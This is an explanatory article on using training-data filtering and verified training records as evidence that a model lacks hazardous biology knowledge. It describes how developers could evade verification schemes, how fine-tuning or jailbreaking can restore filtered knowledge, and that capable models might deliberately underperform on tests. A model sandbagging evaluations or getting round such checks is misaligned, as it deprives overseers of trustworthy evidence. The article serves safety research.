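# Training-data exclusion as evidence in safety cases about hazardous knowledge

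## Safety cases, inability arguments and filtered training data

Training-data exclusion is the practice of keeping a defined class of documents out of an AI model's training data. Developers of large language models use it mainly for dangerous subjects such as the biology of weapons, because a model that was never trained on the material should reveal little of it, however cleverly someone asks. It is less clear how far a regulator, or the developer's own board, can rely on this reasoning. They would have to know that the documents were actually excluded, and they would also need a reason to think that excluding them makes the model safe.

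A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the format to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older practice of checking designs against a rulebook. Critics say the format creates false confidence, and the paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that it works. A developer who writes a safety case has to argue that the risk is low enough, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. A developer who cites data filtering therefore has to explain how removing the documents supports the claim that the risk is low enough.

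### Claims, evidence and the inferences between them

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the inferences that connect them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how these parts fit together in a case about cyberattacks. The top claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to check directly. So the writer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence, such as a model's score on exercises in finding software vulnerabilities.

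The template relies mainly on two kinds of inference. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that the cyber risk is acceptable if the risk from each attack route on a list is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, for example by arguing that the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities in real software because it is bad at the exercises. Each inference needs a supporting claim, in these examples that the list is complete and that the exercises resemble real software. The template also records defeaters, which are specific ways the evidence might fail to support the claim.

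The evidence that Goemans and colleagues list includes test results, expert opinion and internal records such as development logs. Provenance evidence is closest to the logs. It concerns which data and training steps produced a given set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model has learned. Such evidence can support an exclusion claim, which states that the developer used no document meeting a stated hazard criterion in a given training run. The hazard criterion is the rule that decides which documents count as dangerous, such as a keyword list or a classifier threshold.

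Buhl and colleagues add two components that are easy to overlook, an objective and a scope. The objective defines "acceptably safe"; their example is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope states how people can access the system and which later changes would require a new safety case. In their sketch, the case allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, plus further training worth over a tenth of the original computation, and lapses once those allowances are used up. Scope is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, that fine-tuning can change its capabilities, and that a supplier may update a model without telling the firms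 that build on it.

### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain it with a robber and a diamond. One might trust that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, or because the robber does not steal. The inability argument corresponds to a robber who is an infant. It has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model and removed every restriction. Clymer and colleagues give it a standard structure:

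1. A red team, that is, specialists who play the attacker, identifies strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, here meaning extra training on examples of those very tasks.
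4. Fine-tuning of this kind reliably brings out what the system can do.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of deployment.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies.

For the scenario in which a terrorist asks a chatbot for instructions, the illustrative proxy task is for the chatbot to score above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development.

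The demand for fine-tuning exists because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but a failed test might mean that the ability is missing, that the testers asked badly, or that an advanced system held back on purpose. Elicitation is the effort to rule out failures that only look like inability. Clymer and colleagues admit that it can fail because the examples teach the wrong strategy, there are too few of them, the optimisation fails, or a sufficiently advanced system resists. They ask developers to show a margin of safety, so that the model falls far enough short of danger that some missed ability would not matter.

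They rate the argument as strong where it applies but think it scales poorly, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Filtering is interesting partly because it might weaken that link for a single subject, leaving a model that is good at most things and ignorant of one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on filtered data and presented the work as progress towards inability-based safety cases for models that stay on a developer's servers. They base this on resistance to tampering, which is established by testing the model and is a different kind of evidence from a certificate about the training data.

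Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) write in a footnote to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that understanding a system could in theory be enough for an inability argument, without tests. They give what they call a trivial example, that one can conclude from the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early text-only model, that it cannot process audio. The biological case is much harder. GPT-2 has no input channel for sound, whereas a text model that never read a virology paper can still learn from one, and it has read plenty of related biology. They also warn in the footnote that highly autonomous systems might gain affordances (means of acting, such as access to a tool) that nobody deliberately gave them.

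Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases may increasingly have to rely on evidence from a model's internals or training process, because capable systems might change their behaviour to pass tests. However, they say this about arguments other than inability, and they expect inability arguments to become less central as models become more dangerous. Their remark is a reason to take training records seriously, but it does not endorse using those records to prove that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

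### Pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval and filtering

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer adjusts an untrained network's weights, over billions of words or more, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A model gets most of its factual knowledge at this stage. O'Brien and colleagues' main models are small by commercial standards, at 6.9 billion weights, but each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

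Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, to give it a style, specialise it or make it refuse certain requests. The result is a derivative model. Anyone can make one from an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and change.

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. Software searches a collection or the web and places what it finds in the model's input, and the model draws on those passages as it answers. The model only needs to have learned to read beforehand.

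In data filtering, the developer removes material that meets the hazard criterion from the collection, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. The result is called a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, checked every document against a list of biological keywords, then either dropped the flagged documents or sent them to a classifier for further review. In pretraining, their keyword filter discarded 8.42% of documents. Removing whole documents is crude because an otherwise harmless text may contain a few unwanted lines, which is one reason *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

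### Knowledge, skill and disposition

Whether a model gives dangerous help depends on its factual knowledge, practical skill and disposition. Factual knowledge is what a paper or textbook can state. Practical skill is the ability to make a procedure work, including seeing why it failed. Disposition is whether the model tries to comply with a harmful request.

Developers already test for skill separately from recall. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test what it calls hazardous-knowledge recall, and tests troubleshooting with 108 laboratory procedures that each contain a planted error. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tacit knowledge as skills that people obtain through real-world execution. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models on questions whose answers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b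 Model Card* (2025), only people who have tried the protocol themselves would know. Every model in that comparison beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Since these models have no hands-on laboratory experience, some of what passes for hands-on knowledge must be available from text, or by reasoning from it. A good part of that text is probably ordinary laboratory writing that a filter aimed at weapons would leave in place.

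Filtering seems to affect a model's disposition differently from its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack. They speculate that a model can learn toxicity and willingness to comply from almost any text because neither requires precise information, while it learns specific scientific facts from a small share of the documents. If so, exclusion mainly affects factual knowledge, and a filtered model might agree to a harmful request but have nothing accurate to offer.

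### WMDP-Bio

Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so researchers use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. For biology the usual choice is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the proxy together with a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The full benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, has 4,157 questions in one copy of the paper and 3,668 in the conference version. Academics and consultants wrote questions about the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and about closely related topics, and removed any that experts judged sensitive.

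Li and colleagues held back 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a check. Two models got similar scores on this private set and on WMDP-Bio, both before and after the forgetting procedure. This is decent support for using WMDP-Bio as a proxy, though it comes from only two models and one kind of intervention, and neither model was trained on filtered data. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, which is the only inference an inability argument needs. They add that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon.

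*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), however, says the test's chemistry questions do not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use the knowledge in a task with several steps. The same holds for biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also involve interpreting images and using tools. The score can mislead even about knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46%.

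With filtered models, the filter and the benchmark can also share sources. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from the documents in the WMDP-Bio "forget" set, which Li and colleagues had assembled from the papers behind the benchmark's questions. A low score therefore shows that the filter removed the material the benchmark tests, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology that neither covers.

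### The chain from excluded documents to acceptable risk

To use filtering in an inability argument, a developer has to travel from a fact about documents to a judgement about risk:

1. The developer excluded the documents from training.
2. So the model's weights lack the knowledge.
3. So derivative models lack it.
4. So the deployed system cannot supply it.
5. So the risk is acceptable.

Every "so" in this list is an inference that needs its own side-claims. Even if a developer proved the opening claim beyond doubt, the argument could still fail at a later step.

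Training records that outsiders can check might prove that hazardous data was excluded. Such records would improve on current practice. A 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how. Even then, the proof can only be as good as the criterion for what counts as hazardous. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its cleanest training set has "0%" unsafe images only according to the labelling tool used to build it. The filtered data still contains any unsafe images the tool missed.

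How well excluding documents keeps knowledge out of a model's weights depends on how the model generalizes. Filtered language models score much lower on biological proxy tests, but a model might still work out a missing fact from related ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that researchers were surprised to find knowledge in early language models that seemed to be absent from the training data.

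For derivative models, the argument depends on what other people do. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that users may restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. Harm does not always require malice. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output for every model. This result seems unlikely to carry over to biology, because producing unsafe images may be more like a disposition than like knowing a precise fact. Even so, a safety case for an open-weight model cannot reasonably be expected to show that all derivative models lack the filtered knowledge. It is more feasible to estimate how much data, computation and money it would take to bring a filtered model up to the level of its unfiltered counterpart on the filtered subject.

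Evidence about a model's training data also does not cover information the model receives after deployment, which may come from a search tool or from documents that users paste in. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use biological information when it is provided in context.

Judging whether the risk is acceptable requires the safety case's objective and an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. Knowing whether the model can supply the excluded facts is not enough to determine uplift. A model that cannot supply them might still help a would-be attacker with planning or with a failed experiment. If the attacker could have found the facts with an ordinary search, a model that supplies them might add little.

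## What a verified exclusion claim proves about a training run

An exclusion claim describes what happened inside a developer's data centre. An outsider who has only the finished weights cannot check it directly, because nobody can recover a list of training documents from the weights. The developer therefore has to keep records during the run, and a verifier has to be able to tell true records from invented ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed the verification of training data as an open problem. Researchers have since made progress on small models.

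### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, meaning any protocol by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. With high probability, the protocol must accept an honest developer and reject any false dataset that a cheat could feasibly construct. A verifier could meet both conditions by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined.

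In their scheme the developer instead hands over a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The developer could cheat in two ways. It could invent checkpoints that the declared data could never have produced, or it could find an innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights when someone honestly trains on it, for instance by picking starting weights already close to the target.

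Choi and colleagues derive the run's randomness from the training data to block the search for an innocent-looking dataset that would fit the saved checkpoints. The developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes, and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the documents. If the developer later swaps even one document in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the saved checkpoints no longer fit the starting weights and order that it produces.

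A verifier can test for invented checkpoints because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on than comparable text it has never seen. For each checkpoint, the verifier measures this advantage on a sample of the documents that the developer claims to have used just before it. If the advantage is missing, the verifier can retrain that segment from the previous checkpoint and compare the results. With a sample of 1% of the documents, the tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any retraining. In experiments, most of which used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, the tests caught transcripts that spliced two runs together or filled a gap with artificial checkpoints.

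The method is weakest at detecting undeclared data, which is what an exclusion claim most needs it to do. The memorization test only works on documents the verifier knows about, and a developer who hides documents will not declare them. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding undeclared data to one of a run's 18 segments, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. The memorization test detected neither addition. Retraining the segment exposed both, but the verifier first has to pick the right segment, and the researchers concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. The dangerous papers on a subject are a tiny fraction of a training set, so a developer could restore them with a modest addition.

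### Training Witnesses, step by step

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) narrows this gap by checking individual training steps, where the earlier scheme checked segments a thousand steps long. They want to make machine-learning research easier to trust, for example by showing readers that a model did not train on the test it was scored on. The same method applies to hazardous documents.

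A training step takes three inputs: the current weights, a batch of data, and the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics (such as averages of recent adjustments) that help set the size of the next adjustment. It produces new weights and a new optimizer state. The developer declares the program that does this in advance. The software compiles the program, measures its size and signs it, because a large enough program could have training data hidden inside it. For each step the software then does the following:

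1. Before the update, it records commitments to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. A commitment is a fingerprint that ties the developer to some data without displaying it.
2. After the update, it records commitments to the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from the records so far and uses it to decide whether to replay the step. The developer has already committed to the result by then, so cannot cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked.
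4. If it selects the step, it reruns the declared program on the saved inputs and compares the outcome with the committed one.
5. It signs the record, includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key. Anyone who later alters or deletes a record breaks the chain.

The commitment to the weights must take little compute because the software computes it at every step. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result, which the authors call a sketch. Anyone who holds the finished model can compute the same sketch and look it up in the chain, which ties the released weights to the recorded run. A sketch cannot detect every change to the weights, but the authors prove that any change it misses must alter many weights at once. For the optimizer state, they use a hash with random parameters, repeated over several rounds. Each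 extra round at least halves the chance that two different states get the same fingerprint.

Each batch gets an ordinary cryptographic hash and a rolling hash for every sequence of L consecutive tokens, where L is the length of the shortest passage that counts as a sample. The rolling hashes let someone who has a particular text check whether it occurs anywhere in the record.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their reference run trained a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two graphics processors. With 1% of steps replayed, it took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory, which makes the method practical for academic models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has about 200 times as many weights, and it is not yet known whether the overhead stays this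 low across thousands of processors.

### How many hidden steps escape

Suppose the software replays each step with probability p, and the developer trains on undeclared documents in k steps. The probability that the software replays none of those k steps is (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, this is about 37% for k = 100 and about 1% for k = 460.

Liu and Sharma's theorem is much weaker than this. It bounds the probability that k hidden steps escape at ε^k, where ε is the larger of 1 − p and 1 − p·g/N. Here N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter while leaving the sketch untouched. Because g cannot exceed N, ε always equals 1 − p·g/N. Take N as 2.02 billion and, for illustration, g as 1,000. At p = 1%, the bound for 460 hidden steps is 99.9998%, and it falls to 1% only after roughly 930 million hidden steps.

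The difference arises because a replay checks the sketch, the whole optimizer state, and only one randomly chosen weight. The theorem has to cover an attacker who leaves the optimizer state exactly as declared and hides the entire change from the sketch, so that only the random weight could reveal it. The lemma behind the theorem does give 1 − p for any step that alters the optimizer state. Ordinary training on extra documents alters it whenever the optimizer keeps running averages, as the widely used AdamW does. The simple formula therefore holds for a developer who just secretly adds documents to the run, but not for one who designs the changes to evade the sketch.

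Liu and Sharma tried the evasive attack on a model with 100 million weights, optimizing them to change its behaviour on chosen texts while trying to keep the sketch unchanged. The sketch still revealed every attempt they report. Attempts that came closer to evading detection also made the model worse on ordinary text. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of attack on one small model. Comparing more weights in each replay would probably strengthen the theorem considerably, and the rerun already computes all of them.

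In the simple formula, k counts steps, and a step can hold many documents, so a small set of hidden documents is hard to catch. The GPT-2 runs by Choi and colleagues used 491,520 tokens per step. At that batch size, 50,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each fit into about 102 steps and would go undetected 36% of the time at p = 1%. Five hundred such documents fit into one or two steps and would go undetected about 98% of the time. In their experiments with undeclared data, Liu and Sharma spread the material evenly through the run, which gives the replays the most chances to hit it. To catch a single hidden step 99% of the time, the software would have to replay 99% of all steps. How much this matters depends on how few fine-tuning steps can restore the missing knowledge.

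A developer might also repeat the run until the random checks miss the hidden steps. Liu and Sharma rule this out by assuming that the verifier issues a one-time number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure. They add that, at p = 1%, a cheat would need about 100 full runs to succeed even without this safeguard. That estimate looks too optimistic, because a cheat with 100 hidden steps would have a 37% chance of escape each time and would need fewer than three runs on average. The scheme's security therefore depends on the verifier strictly counting attempts.

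### What the verifier has to trust and see

The replays happen on the developer's own machines, so the verifier mostly checks signed records, which are only as trustworthy as the software that signs them. The version Liu and Sharma analyse in their proofs uses cryptographic attestation, but the version they built uses an obfuscated program that they assume the developer cannot forge, copy or modify. They had an AI agent attack this program for eight hours without success, but did not commission a full professional security audit. Obfuscation seems adequate for a research leaderboard, but a safety case has to consider a company with a billion-dollar model and full control of the hardware. In that setting, the assumption that the program is secure is probably the weakest part of the evidence.

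The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although graphics processors round their results, and that the verifier has the full starting state of the run.

The verifier generally has to see the training data. Liu and Sharma say that their method certifies exclusion in the fully open setting, where the verifier has both the model and the data. In a table, they also say it can show that test questions stayed out of training when only the weights are open. Both can be true, because a verifier who already has the test questions can hash them and search the training record for matches without seeing anything else. This does not work for documents that the verifier has never seen and could only recognise as dangerous by reading them, so a claim that hazardous documents were excluded should rely on the narrower statement about the fully open setting.

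### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Applied to training, it would let a developer prove that a model came from a committed dataset while keeping both secret. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) set out this goal in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, but generating the proofs is slow. Their system needs 882 seconds to prove one training iteration of an image network with 10.1 million weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report 122 to 249 seconds for one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, on models of 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving pretraining would take far longer, because it updates every weight over thousands of steps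 or many more.

One way to reduce the computation is to leave the training run out of the proof, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) do in *zkLLMPoT*. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The proof takes 131 seconds for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-weight model. It certifies a test result, and the researchers warn against reading it as a guarantee about the model's provenance.

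*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to verifying an exclusion claim. It describes proofs that fail if the developer trains on any example that a stated data policy doesn't allow. The proofs keep the training examples hidden, but they only cover fine-tuning.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that zero-knowledge proofs could cover the largest pretraining runs if developers committed to their intermediate results during training and proved only a random sample of them. They include data-content filters among the claims that a verification method should cover. The design has not been built, and a proof of concept is estimated to be about 36 months away. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network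 works on each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking sampled records in isolated facilities first and keeping zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan "if and when they mature", which seems the right order for now.

### Matching text and judging meaning

The rolling hashes in Training Witnesses find only exact passages. If the match length L is 50 tokens, a document with every fiftieth token changed goes undetected, as does a translation or a paraphrase. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the same laboratory method may appear in a thesis, a patent and a forum post with hardly a sentence in common. A developer could therefore prove that a thousand listed papers never entered the run, even though the model might have been trained on all the information in them from other sources.

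Whether a document is hazardous depends on its meaning, so the hazard criterion usually has to be a classifier. The provable claim is then that a named classifier cleared every committed document. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that could in principle support this claim without disclosing the data. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any function over the committed data, which could be a hazard classifier.

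The proofs take a great deal of computation, however. Xia and colleagues report that proving one run of GPT-2 on a short input takes 21.8 seconds on a single server. At that rate, the proofs for a classifier of that size and 500 million documents would take about 345 years of server time. A verifier who may read the documents can run the classifier directly, with only the usual amount of computation.

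The parties must agree in advance on the exact classifier, including its weights and threshold, because a developer who can adjust the threshold afterwards can make any dataset pass. A dishonest developer who has the classifier could also reword dangerous documents until they pass. Liang and colleagues address a similar problem by having the developer commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test. An auditor could similarly apply an extra, undisclosed classifier after the developer has committed to the dataset but before the expensive training run begins.

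### What a truthful certificate can leave in

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer starts with 500 million documents, of which 50,000 are hazardous. The classifier flags 99% of the hazardous documents (99% recall). The developer removes those 49,500, and the other 500 stay in the training set. The certificate's claim that the classifier passed every document used in training would still be true.

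With 95% recall, 2,500 hazardous documents would remain, and with 99.9% recall, 50 would remain. About one document in a million in the filtered set would be hazardous, so an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about three million.

The developer estimates recall by running the classifier on documents that people have already labelled as hazardous. If these are mostly English journal articles, 99% recall on them is weak evidence of the classifier's recall on Russian dissertations or scanned laboratory notes. The 500 missed documents are also unlikely to be a random sample, since classifiers tend to miss whole types of document. A safety case should therefore report recall separately for each language and type of source, and estimate how many hazardous documents remain. Experiments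 are needed to determine what a model learns from a few hundred leaked documents.

### Which training the claim has to cover

Pretraining is only the first of several stages in which a model can learn a fact. An exclusion claim that stops there can be true and still mislead, so it also has to cover the following:

- Mid-training, the stage in which many developers continue training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, often heavy in science and code. A collection chosen for its scientific quality may well contain more hazardous biology per document than the web does.
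- Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training text, so the developer cannot commit to the data beforehand. The scheme by Choi and colleagues does not apply to it for this reason. A record of each batch, as in Training Witnesses, could in principle include the generated text, although Liu and Sharma's tests concern pretraining.
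- Synthetic data written by other models. If the model that wrote the text had read the excluded papers, it may pass on their content in new words. The classifier should check this text like any other, and the record should name the model that produced it.
- Training that starts from existing weights. A perfect record of such a run shows nothing about what the starting weights had already learned, and Liu and Sharma make no claim about this. They assume that the verifier, who has the starting weights, could see any large amount of hidden information in them by inspection. That is a doubtful assumption about billions of numbers that nobody can read as text.

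When a developer trains a model from scratch, the seed scheme of Choi and colleagues would solve the problem of starting weights, because the verifier can regenerate the random weights and compare them with the recorded ones. For a derivative model, the verifier needs an equally good record for the original model and for any model before that.

### The strongest claim available today

These methods support a precise claim for a language model of up to about two billion weights, if the developer trained it from scratch without reinforcement learning and the verifier may read the training data. No published system has shown the same for a frontier model. In the wording below, the capital letters and the symbols p, r, t and k stand for values that the developer would fill in:

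> The released weights, with fingerprint W, match the final checkpoint in the signed training record T. The record begins from random weights that the verifier regenerated from seed S, and it covers every training stage up to release. The verifier read the committed data and ran classifier C on every document, including text written by other models. C, which the parties fixed before training, scored every document below threshold t. On labelled test set L, C flagged r% of hazardous documents. The recording software replayed each step with probability p and found no mismatch. If the developer had simply trained on undeclared documents in k steps, with an optimizer that keeps running averages, the replays would have missed it with probability (1 − p)^k. The claim assumes that the developer did not tamper with the recording software, did not design weight changes to evade the fingerprint, and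 attempted the run only once.

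## Three views of how much exclusion can support

People who work on filtering disagree about what a regulator should conclude from the certificate quoted above, even if the regulator accepts every word of it. The most confident view is that a model that never saw the documents cannot give the dangerous help, so the certificate can by itself support an inability argument. A more cautious view is that exclusion closes some routes to harm and leaves others open, so the developer needs further safeguards. Sceptics think exclusion adds little and would rather put the effort into testing the model and safeguarding its use. Some people hold one view for models on a company's servers and another for open-weight models.

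### Exclusion as the basis of an inability argument

In a blog post for EleutherAI, a research group that releases open-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues start from the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model (one whose refusals an attacker has completely bypassed) "is unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". In their example, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb would be of little use to a bomber even if it never refused a question.

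Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse or to forget, but the weights may still hold the hazardous knowledge it learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues open *Deep Ignorance* with a quotation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argue that fine-tuning usually puts a "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls the resulting contest between developers and attackers a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game". If the developer excluded the hazardous documents from the start, the model should have no such knowledge to revive.

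This reasoning requires that the knowledge come from documents a filter can find, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that models learn precise facts from a small share of their training text. An unlisted telephone number is an extreme example, because a model that never saw it cannot reveal it, however hard someone tries to extract the number. The reasoning probably applies less well to dangerous biology, which consists partly of exact details and partly of knowledge that follows from ordinary biology.

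An inability argument like the one Clymer and colleagues set out also needs evidence that fine-tuning does not restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues connect filtering with inability-based safety cases by citing several earlier arguments that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably "fundamentally lacks neural circuitry for harmful behaviors".

Their argument rests on attacks, but extending it to training records is reasonable. If an attack fails and the attackers know that the model never saw the relevant documents, a real gap in its knowledge becomes a more likely explanation than a badly run attack.

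A training record also does not depend on the model's cooperation, whereas a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. Most of the recorded events happened before the model could do this, and nothing it does in a test can change them. The exception is training text that the model wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues don't make this argument. It is closer to Buhl and colleagues' remark about evidence from the training process.

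Stephen Casper, who led the *Deep Ignorance* project with Kyle O'Brien, gave the strongest statement of this view. In the University of Oxford press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous...* (2025), he said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team's results support a weaker claim. The filtered models improved on the biological proxy test when the researchers fine-tuned them on relevant papers, but they still scored below the unfiltered model.

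In its post, the EleutherAI team is more careful on this point. It claims tamper-resistance but not tamper-robustness, and it doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. It hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little data. This is a substantial concession for a safety case, because the argument then rests partly on how much data an attacker can get, which a training record doesn't show.

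The inability argument is therefore most plausible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, has no search tool, and cannot be fine-tuned by customers. Even then, a user can paste a document into the conversation.

### Exclusion as one layer among several

O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Deep Ignorance* that careful data selection is not enough by itself. They recommend defence in depth, which safety engineers also call the Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all of them line up. Combining safeguards with holes in different places makes that less likely.

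They tested this by combining filtering with circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking is extra training after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject while trying to preserve everything else. The two methods fail in different places:

- A filtered model can still answer a question about the excluded subject if the passage with the answer is in its input. Circuit-breaking largely prevents this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from.
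- Fine-tuning undoes circuit-breaking quickly, even when the fine-tuning text has nothing to do with biology. Filtering holds up much longer, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

Models with both safeguards also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one. However, none of the combinations withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant passage. This limits the Swiss cheese argument for open-weight models, because an attacker with the weights can search for holes in the safeguards and combine several methods, while accidents get through the holes only by chance.

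A closed-weight developer has more safeguards available, including control over who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied documents is a weakness when anyone can supply them, but in this arrangement it would make it easier to serve legitimate scientists. In a later online discussion, Kyle O'Brien proposed giving almost everyone a version trained on filtered data and giving registered biologists a second version trained further on the removed material. Under that scheme, the exclusion claim would cover only the general version, and the biologists' version would need its own safety case.

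Anthropic has described a third design. The company considers control over what a model knows a more robust protection than refusals and screening, but it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Its researchers have shown that they can confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) to a slice of a model's weights and then remove the slice. A developer could train a model once this way and offer versions with and without the knowledge. But because the developer would have trained on the hazardous documents, its safety case could not claim exclusion and would have to show that the removal worked.

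Developers of open-weight models cannot control access to them. *Deep Ignorance* also quotes the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which notes that nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety", because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the model's input. He cited *Deep Ignorance* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. In his view a robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject at all, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem and wants developers to invest in it immediately.

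O'Brien also worries that his own earlier work, *Deep Ignorance*, gave too rosy a picture of filtering. He now thinks its main message should have been that filtering prevents learning but is insufficient when attackers have the weights. He singled out a footnote's argument that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model would probably provide little uplift. He attributes this argument to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. He writes that he knows how to program and still gets tremendous uplift from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

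His example comes from software, where an agent can run its code, see the error and try again within minutes. Laboratory biology is slower and requires hands-on work, so the uplift there may be much smaller. But the reasoning in the footnote fails in both fields. Two people with the same library can get very different amounts out of it, and a model that reads quickly and plans well can help someone who already has every document. Filtering may leave this kind of help in place, because it removes facts and is meant to preserve general ability.

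O'Brien also worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, but there is little evidence that they do. Someone replying to his post had seen little from open-model developers about filtering and asked which companies he meant. The example that came up was Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which says it filtered training data to limit a new model's hacking ability. The person who raised it thought the results on Moonshot's private tests looked weak.

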